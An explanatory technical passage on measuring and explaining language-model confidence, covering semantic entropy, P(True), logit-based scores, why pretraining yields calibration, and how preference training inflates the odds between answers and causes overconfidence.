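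Methods differ in how they choose the weights. One option is to delete a token and measure how much the meaning of the answer changes. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes MARS, which weights tokens by their contribution to the meaning and uses the result in place of the length-normalised score. SAR, one of the methods in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025), also reweights probabilities by relevance. The same paper describes claim-conditioned probability, which scores a single claim within a longer text by replacing the claim's tokens with alternatives the model might have generated. This suits long answers that mix true and false statements, where one score for the whole text would be of little use.

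Weighting requires a judgement about which words matter, and errors in that judgement carry over to the score. Even with weighting, a relevant word may have a low probability because the model could have said the same thing differently.

### One meaning, many wordings

Asked for the capital of France, a model might reply "Paris" with probability 0.40, "It's Paris" with 0.30 and "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.15. The most likely string has a probability of only 0.40, but the model gives the answer Paris with a probability of 0.85. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which share a meaning but not their wording. The probability of a meaning $m$ is the sum over all the strings $z$ that express it:

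$$P(m \mid x) = \sum_{z \text{ means } m} p(z \mid x)$$

Length normalisation doesn't recover this sum. If the three replies have one, three and six tokens, the geometric means of their token probabilities are 0.40, 0.67 and 0.73. The least likely wording has the highest score. The same answer also gets three different confidences, none of them close to 0.85.

Kadavath and colleagues gave a reason for showing the options in multiple-choice questions: the same answer can be worded in different ways. Without the options, probability is split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and they would not expect a calibrated response. Nobody can list every wording of an answer to an open question, so the total probability across wordings has to be estimated from samples.

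### Sampled confidence and semantic entropy

To compute sampled confidence, a researcher asks the model the same question several times, groups the replies by meaning and takes the share of replies in the largest group. If eight of ten replies mean Paris, the sampled confidence is 0.80, close to the 0.85 it estimates. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* groups the replies by having a strong language model reduce each one to a short standard answer. Replies should be sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unmodified. A lower temperature makes likely tokens likelier and so usually inflates the share. The next section explains why base models are often well calibrated by this measure.

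Sampled confidence requires only text, so it also works with commercial models that don't return token probabilities. But it is imprecise with few samples. If the true probability is 0.85, the standard error is 0.11 for ten replies and still 0.04 for a hundred.

Semantic entropy uses the same groups but measures how widely the replies spread over all of them. If $P(C_k)$ is the probability of group $C_k$, then

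$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_{k} P(C_k) \log_2 P(C_k).$$

Suppose the ten replies are "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, the full sentence naming Paris once, "Lyon" once and "Marseille" once. The entropy over the five strings is 2.05 bits, which suggests great uncertainty, but the entropy over the three meanings is 0.92 bits.

The usual way to form the groups is with an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. Two replies belong in the same group if each follows from the other. There are two common ways to calculate the group probabilities. *HalluScan* (2026) uses each group's share of the replies, so Paris gets 0.80. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up the sequence probabilities within each group and divides by the total over all replies. With this second method, the result depends on how repeated strings are counted.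 If "Lyon" has a probability of 0.10 and "Marseille" 0.05, counting each different string once gives Paris exactly 0.85. Counting every reply gives it 0.95, because likely strings then have both a higher weight and more copies.

Like the entropy over answer letters, semantic entropy is useful only for ranking unless someone first converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. It also has one value per question, so a user who received the reply "Lyon" would see the same 0.92 bits as a user who received "Paris". Sampled confidence differs between these replies if the researcher uses the share of samples in the reply's group, which is 0.1 for Lyon.

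The main drawback of both scores is the compute they require. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) used ten samples per question for semantic entropy, which multiplied the compute for generation by ten. The number of entailment checks grows with the square of the number of samples. Ten replies form 45 pairs, and each pair needs a check in both directions. The entailment model also makes mistakes, especially on the short answers of TriviaQA. When it classifies two equivalent replies as different, it splits a group and raises the entropy. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimator of semantic entropy that reached the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average.

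Sampling more replies doesn't help if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Its sampled confidence is then 1 and its semantic entropy 0. Ma, Pan and colleagues report that in some datasets the answer was wrong for nearly half of the questions on which all replies agreed. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) therefore uses a semantic score only if the replies fall into at least two groups. If they all agree, a trained classifier scores the answer from its token probabilities instead.

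### Asking the model whether its answer is true

P(True) turns a free-text answer back into a multiple-choice question, which removes the problems of length and wording. In the method of Kadavath and colleagues, the model first answers the question at temperature 1. The researcher then puts the question and the answer into a new prompt:

> Question: Which city is the capital of Australia?
> Proposed Answer: The capital is Canberra.
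> Is the proposed answer:
> (A) True
> (B) False
> The proposed answer is:

Finally, the researcher reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next part of the text. If they are 0.54 and 0.18, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a P(True) of 0.75. Other versions, such as the lm-polygraph score in the previous section, use the probability of the word "True" instead of "(A)".

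P(True) is a logit-based measure, even though the model is judging its own answer. A score of 0.75 comes from a softmax over next-token logits, as with the confidence in an answer letter, and not from the model writing that it is 75% sure. P(True) therefore requires access to token probabilities and has the same readout problems as an answer letter. Its advantage is that the whole judgement fits into one token, however long the answer is and however many ways it could be phrased.

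Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, predicting the last word of a passage, school mathematics problems and short programs. P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5 without worked examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with 20. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, which measures how well P(True) separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

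Models' own answers were harder for them to judge than answers from elsewhere. When the 52-billion-parameter model judged the right and wrong options of existing multiple-choice questions, it was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1. Answers from smaller models were also easier for all models to classify. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, or that the model is overconfident about them.

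Showing the model five of its own samples before asking whether one of them is correct improved P(True) considerably on short-answer tasks, and less on mathematics and programming. If the samples are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington, the model evaluates Monroe with the three alternatives in its prompt. This variant partly combines P(True) with sampled confidence, and it requires the extra computation of sampling.

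### Scores from raw logits

All the token-based scores so far start from softmax probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 30 and 28. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, argue that the softmax therefore discards useful information. In their view, a logit grows as the model is trained on more similar text, so logits of 30 and 28 reflect more evidence than logits of 20 and 18.

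Token probabilities alone can't distinguish a model that has learned several right answers from one that has learned none. When Llama 2 was asked to name a US president, it gave its most likely first name, "Barack", a probability of only 0.377, because it had learned many correct answers. When asked about the future of the universe, it gave a high probability to the one hypothesis it had learned, although physicists haven't settled the question.

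Their method, LogTokU, takes the $K$ largest logits $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ at each position as amounts of evidence. It measures the model's lack of knowledge as

$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha_k + 1)}.$$

EU is 0.050 for the logits 20 and 18, and 0.033 for 30 and 28. A second quantity, AU, measures how evenly the evidence is spread over the candidates. The reliability of a token is $1/(\text{AU} \times \text{EU})$, and the reliability of an answer is the average over its least reliable tokens. The first token of a president's name can count as reliable despite its low probability, because several candidates have high logits.

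Ma, Chen and colleagues tested LogTokU with six Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.80, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for the entropy of the token probabilities, 0.61 to 0.68 for the probabilities themselves, and 0.49 to 0.63 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy's disadvantage is partly specific to this kind of question, since a model that has learned a misconception will repeat it consistently.

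The theoretical case for raw logits is weaker than these results. The logit $z_k$ of a token splits exactly into two parts:

$$z_k = \log p_k + L, \qquad L = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The softmax removes the overall level $L$. The standard training loss depends only on $p_k$, so adding a constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. Ma, Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but they rewrite the loss as a sum of terms, one of which penalises large logits, and conclude that training still constrains the level. The other terms cancel this penalty, because the sum is still the same loss. The level may still carry information, because it depends on the model's internal activations and on how training proceeds, but experiments would need to show whether it does. There is also no reason to expect the levels of different models to be comparable.

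*Semantic Energy* applies the idea to groups of sampled answers. It averages the logits of the tokens in each answer, adds up these averages within a group and divides by the total number of samples. The result is the group's share of the samples multiplied by its average logit. Ma, Pan and colleagues compared this score with semantic entropy on TriviaQA and on CSQA, a set of questions in Chinese:

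| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE 21B, CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE 21B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

The figures are AUROCs. The last column covers only questions on which all samples had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is always 0 on these questions, so its AUROC is 0.50 by definition, and any informative score would beat it. Since a raw logit contains $\log p_k$, ordinary token probabilities might explain some or all of the gain. A comparison with only semantic entropy can't show whether they do.

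A fairer test would score the same answers with and without the level. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) sets up this comparison for ranking scientific hypotheses, computing both $-\log p_k$ and $-z_k$ for every token. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) includes a baseline that uses only $L$, averaged over the answer. Such tests require an open-weight model, because the level cannot be recovered from the log probabilities that a commercial interface returns. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) works around this by training an open model to reproduce a closed model's answers, then using the open model's logits. The score then depends on how closely the open model imitates the closed one.

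### How the scores rank on free-text tasks

Comparing the scores requires a rule for deciding which free-text answers are right. Liang and colleagues note that papers use different rules, such as an exact match with the reference or equivalence in meaning, but compare their results as if the rules were the same. For instance, the test of LogTokU on TruthfulQA counted an answer as correct if its automatically measured similarity to the reference exceeded 0.5. Comparing scores within a single study avoids much of this problem.

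Ou and colleagues tested 21 uncertainty methods, 16 of them on answers the models gave without writing out their reasoning. The models were Qwen3 (1.7 and 4 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and DeepSeek-V3. The tasks were trivia from TriviaQA, school mathematics from GSM8K and programming problems from HumanEval. They ranked the methods overall using seven metrics, including AUROC, ECE and the Brier score, with results averaged across the four smaller models.

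Two sampling-based scores, Deg and EigV, ranked highest. Both measure how similar the sampled answers are in meaning. Deg uses the average similarity between answers, and EigV estimates how many different meanings they contain, without sorting them into strict groups. Plain sequence probability ranked next and was the best score that needs only one answer. P(True) was in the third tier, along with confidence that the model writes out as a number.

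The detailed results for the smallest Qwen3 model on TriviaQA show how close many of the scores are:

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.676 | 0.524 | 0.369 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.710 | 0.739 | 0.694 |
| MARS (token weighting) | 0.717 | 0.659 | 0.583 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.699 | 0.662 | 0.591 |
| Deg | 0.699 | 0.503 | 0.453 |
| EigV | 0.699 | 0.503 | 0.440 |
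| P(True) | 0.650 | 0.507 | 0.408 |

Length normalisation improved the ranking of answers but made calibration much worse. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is never lower than their product, and this model was wrong on most questions, so raising its confidence increased the error. The product had a lower ECE partly because it gives low scores to all but very short or very predictable answers. If the model were usually right, those low scores would be underconfident. The sequence probability's good overall rank is therefore weak evidence that its values are trustworthy.

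The other two tasks separate the scores less clearly. On HumanEval, the length-normalised probability had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.56 for the sequence probability and 0.55 for Deg. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.04 because the test has 164 problems. On GSM8K, the smallest Qwen3 model got almost everything wrong when it had to answer without reasoning, which left too few right answers to test the ranking usefully.

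P(True) varied less between tasks than most scores, but more between models. Averaged over the ranking metrics and tasks, it did about 12% better on Qwen3 than on Llama 3.2, and about 10% better on the larger model of each family than on the smaller one. All four models in the overall ranking are small, so P(True) might rank higher with more capable models. For small models on TriviaQA, Deg had an AUROC of 0.70 despite needing extra samples, against 0.71 for a length-normalised probability that the model computes anyway while writing its answer.

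## Why pretrained models' token probabilities tend to be calibrated

Base models' token probabilities often match their accuracy, although nobody trains these models to report confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's calibration chart for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which shows that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning. Pretraining likely produces this calibration because it minimises a loss that a miscalibrated model can usually lower just by changing its confidence.

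### The loss at 0.7 and at 0.6

This quantity is the cross-entropy loss. For each token in the training text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on a set of two-option questions, but is right on only 60% of them. Its average loss is

$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 = 0.696.$$

If it gave the same answers a probability of 0.6, the loss would be

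$$-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 = 0.673.$$

Lowering the probability further raises the loss again:

| Probability of the preferred answer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss at 60% accuracy | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.696 | 0.778 | 0.984 |

This gain requires no new knowledge, since the model still chooses the same answers and its accuracy doesn't change. With more than two options, the gain is also 0.023 if the other options share the freed probability in proportion to their original probabilities.

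In general, if the accuracy is $a$ and the probability is $q$, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{d}{dq}\bigl[-a \ln q - (1-a)\ln(1-q)\bigr] = \frac{q-a}{q(1-q)},$$

which is zero only when $q = a$. Kalai and colleagues give a version for whole texts. They multiply the probability of every text above a certain threshold by a factor $s$ and rescale so that all probabilities sum to 1. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss equals the total probability the model gives these texts minus their actual share of the data. In the example above, the same calculation gives $0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$. Any slope other than zero means that some other value of $s$ would lower the loss. This condition covers a single threshold, so it is weaker than a low ECE, which requires confidence to match accuracy in every bin.

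### Why an imperfect model can be calibrated

Calibration requires much less than learning the true probability of every text, which no real model comes close to doing. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function that replaces each predicted probability with another, such as "change every 0.7 to 0.6", lowers its expected loss.

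If events with a predicted probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time, no other single number would give a lower loss for them, but if they happen 60% of the time, replacing 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the loss. This holds for proper scoring rules such as cross-entropy and the Brier score. Even a very poor predictor can be calibrated in this sense, such as the earlier classifier that always answered "cat" with confidence 0.7.

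However, minimising the loss doesn't guarantee calibration if the model can't represent the correction. Błasiok and colleagues demonstrate this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. In their example, two classes are equally common, with values of $x$ spread evenly from −3 to 1 in the first class and from −1 to 3 in the second. Where the ranges overlap, the true probability of the second class is 0.5, but the best-fitting curve gives about 0.8 at $x = 0.9$. Logistic regression could predict 0.5 everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated, but the loss would be higher.

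Large neural networks are much more flexible. A few extra layers could compute a correction such as "change 0.7 to 0.6", so a well-trained network has probably already made any correction this simple. This part of the argument is heuristic, because nobody has proved that ordinary training finds all such corrections.

The correction must also lower the loss on new data. Older image classifiers went through small datasets many times, until they fitted nearly every training example. Raising their confidence kept lowering the training loss even when it raised the loss on new images. This could explain why the 110-layer network tested by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues was overconfident. Language models train on far more data, often going through it only once, so their training loss is close to their loss on new text. Developers also monitor the loss on new text and stop training before it rises.

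### From tokens to the meaning of an answer

The loss argument applies directly to an answer letter, which is a single token. It is less obvious why a model should be calibrated over meanings, because pretraining scores only exact tokens. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation. It defines the model's confidence as the total probability of all replies with the most likely meaning. Sampled confidence is an estimate of this total.

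Their argument has three steps, of which they fully prove only one. The proved step extends the result on calibration and loss to groups of replies. Suppose replies that mean "Paris" have a total probability of 0.7, and on questions with this confidence the model is right 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of each of those replies by 0.643 and rescaling lowers the total to 0.6:

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.643}{0.7 \times 0.643 + 0.3} = 0.6$$

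The average loss per question again falls by 0.023. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

The next step is to assume that pretraining has already made every adjustment that would lower the loss and that the model could easily learn. Related work proves a weaker statement, roughly that if small networks can compute an adjustment, it would barely lower the loss of the best network of a slightly larger size.

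The remaining step concerns which adjustments are easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can only make "Paris" replies less likely by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, starting with the first. If $g$ is the chance that a reply will end up meaning "Paris" after a given token, the model must multiply that token's probability by $0.643g + (1 - g)$ and then rescale:

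| First token | Chance that the reply means "Paris" | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0.643 |
| The | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Lyon | 0 | 1 |

The model therefore needs a good estimate of how its reply will end before it has written anything. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could compute the adjustment from such estimates, but they don't prove that training would find it.

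The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers before generating them. A model that would answer "Paris" in 70% of its replies and "Lyon" in 30% only needs to predict those shares, not which answer is right. Researchers can test this condition without knowing the correct answers.

### Testing the theory on base models

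Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They included both base models and post-trained versions. The questions came from four datasets:

- GSM8K, school mathematics problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, trivia questions
- SimpleQA, factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models.

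Each prompt contained five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. Sampled confidence was computed from 50 replies to each question. The mathematics replies were grouped mostly by extracting and comparing their final answers, while a separate language model grouped the trivia and factual replies. The answer counted as right if the largest group matched the reference. The experiments used up to 10,000 questions per dataset and measured calibration with SmoothECE.

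Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied with a phrase or a sentence. Full sentences can word the same answer in many ways, so this result is strong evidence that pretraining alone can produce calibration over meanings. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident, and base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident in mathematics. The theory doesn't predict calibration in either case, and later sections cover both.

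With 50 samples, the confidence for a single question has a standard error of up to 0.07. These errors largely average out over thousands of questions, so the results are more precise for a whole dataset than for any one answer. The results are for sampled confidence, so they don't show that the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities is calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested whether models could predict their own answers. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they trained one adapter per answer style on GSM8K. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to an existing model. Given only the question, the adapted model had to reproduce the distribution of final answers that the original model gave over 50 samples. For the reasoning style, it had to do this without writing out any reasoning.

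Calibration was generally worse where the adapter did badly, as the theory predicts. But this comparison covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one dataset. The adapter did worst mostly on step-by-step reasoning, which differs from direct answers in other ways too. The smallest model's full-sentence answers are more informative because they involved no reasoning, yet were also hard to predict and poorly calibrated.

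### Does calibration improve with scale?

In these experiments, the calibration of base models' direct answers showed no trend with model size, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Developers rarely publish details of training data and compute, so Nakkiran and colleagues also used accuracy as a stand-in for scale. They found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error.

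Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found that larger models were clearly better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and adding five examples to the prompt improved it further. Across the individual tasks, however, accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated.

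Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, used Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All were trained on the same text in the same order, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of size. The effect depended on the task:

| Task | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next token of ordinary text | ECE below 0.1 at every size, with only a small improvement |
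| Predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text | Clear improvement in accuracy and calibration |
| Answering MMLU questions | Accuracy stayed near chance, but ECE fell steadily |

The improvement in calibration on MMLU came from the larger models' confidence falling towards their low accuracy, so it doesn't show that they knew more of the answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more aware of their limits, but less confident guessing would produce the same result.

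Longer training also improved calibration. For the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the ECE on ordinary text fell early and then stayed low while accuracy continued to rise, so a model can be calibrated long before it finishes learning. On MMLU, the ECE fell for most of training but rose at the last checkpoint, possibly because of overfitting. In additional tests on other model families, larger models were mostly better calibrated, although the first LLaMA models were an exception.

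These results don't necessarily contradict each other. Pretraining trains a model to predict ordinary text, so even a small model can be calibrated at it. Answering a multiple-choice question with a letter also requires the model to connect each letter with an option and follow an unfamiliar format, which small models may do badly. If so, size would improve calibration most on tasks that differ from the training text. The studies also used different models, prompts and definitions of confidence, so only a direct comparison on the same models could confirm this explanation.

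### What a difference between logits measures

The loss argument explains why confidence should match accuracy on average. It doesn't show whether a model's logits reflect the strength of the evidence in a particular case. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, examined this with an approach from neuroscience. An ideal observer receives a noisy signal $d$, whose sign determines the choice. The further $d$ is from zero, the more likely the choice is to be right. They tested whether the difference between two answer logits, $\ell_A - \ell_B$, behaves like $d$. With two options, the option-token confidence depends only on the size of this difference:

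$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|\ell_A - \ell_B|}}$$

The experiments used two-choice tasks in which the researchers could control the evidence. For example, the models saw two patches of visual noise and had to say which had higher contrast. Other tasks asked which of two circles was larger and whether a shape was more angular or more round. A model computes the same logits each time it sees the same image, so Kumaran and colleagues varied irrelevant details, such as the exact noise pattern, while keeping the strength of the evidence fixed. They looked for four patterns:

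- Stronger evidence for an option makes the model choose it more often.
- The logit difference moves in the same direction as the evidence.
- Among equally difficult images, answers with a larger logit difference are more often right.
- As the evidence gets stronger, the logit difference grows for right answers but shrinks for wrong ones.

The last pattern follows from the noise. When one patch has much higher contrast, an ideal observer makes a mistake only if noise pushes $d$ to the wrong side of zero, and $d$ then usually ends up just past zero. Mistakes on easy images should therefore have low confidence.

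Qwen2.5-VL 7B showed all four patterns on the three visual tasks. In the contrast task, the logit difference was a better predictor of correctness than image difficulty, with an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.864. The last two patterns also held in every test of Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Gemini Flash 3 except Gemma 3's contrast task, where the logit difference for wrong answers stayed flat. These two patterns also appeared when Qwen and Gemma 3 were asked which of two cities had the larger population, although Qwen answered only 61.8% of those questions correctly.

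All four models had gone through post-training, so these results don't test the effect of pretraining. The four patterns also don't establish calibration, because doubling every logit difference would leave them intact but make the model much more confident. Kumaran and colleagues obtained well-calibrated confidence scores for Qwen after fitting a temperature on separate images.

Another experiment shows the difference between ranking and calibration, because Qwen ranked its answers well but applied far too strict a cutoff. It was told to submit its answer to the contrast question unless the answer had less than a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, mostly those with small logit differences. The submitted answers were 99.95% accurate, compared with 92.2% for all answers. But the withheld answers were right 91.2% of the time, so most of them should have passed the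 60% threshold.

The evidence is less clear for complex images. When Qwen and Gemini answered questions about blurred scenes with several objects, the logit difference still helped predict which answers were right, even after accounting for blur. However, the logit difference didn't shrink for wrong answers as the images became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues leave the interpretation of this result open, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, and an ideal observer's confidence in such a task is unknown.

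### Averages, unfamiliar data and long texts

Calibration is an average over a set of questions, so it can hide large differences between groups of them. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to its answers on 100 questions, half about geography, where it is right 90% of the time, and half about chemistry, where it is right 50% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated over all 100 questions but badly overconfident in chemistry. Nakkiran and colleagues outline an extension of their theory in which a model is calibrated on each group if it can also easily tell which group a question belongs to. That makes such an error less likely for obvious categories like school subjects than for differences that are hard to detect from the question.

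The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, but Kadavath and colleagues found their large base models well calibrated on it when the prompt listed the options. A much smaller change did more harm: when they replaced the last option in MMLU questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 examples in the prompt didn't fix this. Good calibration on a standard benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated on the same questions in another format.

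Kalai and colleagues prove that when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a calibrated base model must get a certain share of them wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by replying "I don't know" whenever it was unsure, but it would no longer match the distribution of its training text.

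Calibration can also worsen as a model writes a long text. During pretraining, every token follows text from the training data, whereas a model writing a long reply continues its own output. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured the effect in base models with up to 72 billion parameters, which continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. They compared the models' uncertainty about their own text (entropy) with their loss on human text. The two should be equal if a model is calibrated in this sense. They were close at the start, but entropy grew as the models wrote more, while the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly.

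Larger models did little better on articles and stories. In the newer model families that Cao and colleagues tested, the error on these texts fell with roughly the 0.13th power of model size, so reducing it tenfold would take a model about fifty million times as large. The error on programs fell faster with scale, perhaps because code contains fewer rare tokens that can disrupt the rest of a model's output. Short answers are much less affected, since the error builds up over many tokens.

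## What instruction tuning and preference training do to token probabilities

During pretraining, a model lowers its loss by matching the frequencies in the training text, which tends to make it well calibrated. Instruction tuning uses the same loss on far less text. Preference training rewards replies that people like, and a model can get a high reward even if the answers it assigns a probability of 0.7 aren't correct 70% of the time. After these two stages, models are often overconfident, and researchers disagree about which stage is mainly responsible.

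### How a reward changes the odds between answers

In RLHF, a reward model gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. It learns to do so from comparisons in which people picked the better of two replies. The language model then trains towards high scores, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the instruction-tuned model it started from. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, give the objective as

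$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution over replies, $\pi$, has moved from the reference distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, so a small $\beta$ allows large changes.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives A a probability of $p_0$. If the new model gives A a probability of $p$, the objective is

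$$p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B - \beta\left[p \ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right].$$

Setting its slope to zero and rearranging gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}.$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds between two answers by a factor that depends only on the reward difference and on $\beta$. If the reference model splits 60/40, the odds are 1.5. With a reward difference of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.5, the factor is $e^2 = 7.4$, and the new odds of 11.1 correspond to a split of about 92/8. The result is very sensitive to $\beta$:

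| $\beta$ | Factor on the odds | Probability of A (was 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.996 |

DPO has the same optimum but trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. In practice, training stops before the optimum, and changing one answer's probability also changes others because all answers depend on the same weights. The formula therefore gives only the direction and rough size of the change.

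The reward adds $(r_A - r_B)/\beta$ to the difference between the two answers' logits. Temperature scaling divides that difference by the same number for every question, so it can't undo the change exactly. In the example, the logit difference grows from 0.41 to 2.41, and dividing by 5.9 would restore it. For a question on which the model started at 90/10, the same reward raises the difference from 2.20 to 4.20, which only needs to be divided by 1.9.

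### When the extra confidence is earned

Higher confidence does no harm if accuracy rises with it. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer 60% on a set of two-option questions and is right on 60% of them, so it is calibrated. Training then applies a reward difference of 1 with a $\beta$ of 0.5. The outcome depends on which answers the reward favours:

| The reward favours | Accuracy after training | Mean confidence after training |
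|---|---|---|
| The right answer, on every question | 100% | 88% |
| The right answer, on 75% of questions | 75% | 88% |
| The answer the model already preferred | 60% | 92% |

In the first case, the model ends up underconfident. In the middle case, which assumes that the reward's errors are unrelated to the model's, accuracy rises by 15 points but confidence rises by 28, so a model can become more accurate and less well calibrated at the same time. In the last case, confidence rises by 32 points even though the model has learned nothing about the questions.

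Bayes' rule gives the justified increase in the odds. If a reward favours the right answer 75% of the time, the odds of the answer it favours should be multiplied by $0.75/0.25 = 3$. If the model already preferred that answer, its odds should rise from 1.5 to 4.5, a confidence of 82%. If the model preferred the other answer, the odds of the favoured one should rise from 0.67 to 2, a confidence of 67%. Training multiplies the odds by 7.4 instead, which produces confidences of 92% and 83%. That factor would be justified if the reward were right 88% of the time. A $\beta$ of 0.91 would give a factor of 3 and keep the model calibrated, but the objective does not make $\beta$ depend on the reliability of the reward.

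Rewards also depend on things unrelated to correctness, such as tone or length. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and others' finding that reward models used in RLHF often favour confident replies, whether or not they are right. A reward difference of this kind is not evidence that an answer is correct, so any confidence it adds is unjustified.

Such rewards can harm the ranking of answers as well as their calibration. If the reward adds the same amount to the preferred answer's logit difference on every question, confidence rises but the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. If the amount varies for reasons unrelated to correctness, the ranking can change. For example, a question with confidence 0.90 and no reward difference stays at 0.90, while one with confidence 0.60 and a reward difference of 1 rises to 0.92 and ranks higher.

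### Preference collapse

People often disagree about which of two replies is better. If 60% prefer reply A, a model that reflected their preferences would write A rather than B 60% of the time. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the tendency of preference-trained models to go beyond this share:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x),$$

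where $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one.

The odds formula shows how this can happen even if the reward model is perfect. Reward models usually assume that the odds of people preferring A are $e^{r_A - r_B}$. Inserting this into the formula gives

$$\text{odds after training} = \text{reference odds} \times (\text{human odds})^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference model and the human judges both favor A 60/40, the trained model gives A a 69% share when $\beta$ is 1, 77% when it is 0.5 and 99% when it is 0.1. A's share would match the human judges' 60% if $\beta$ were 1 and the reference model had no preference.

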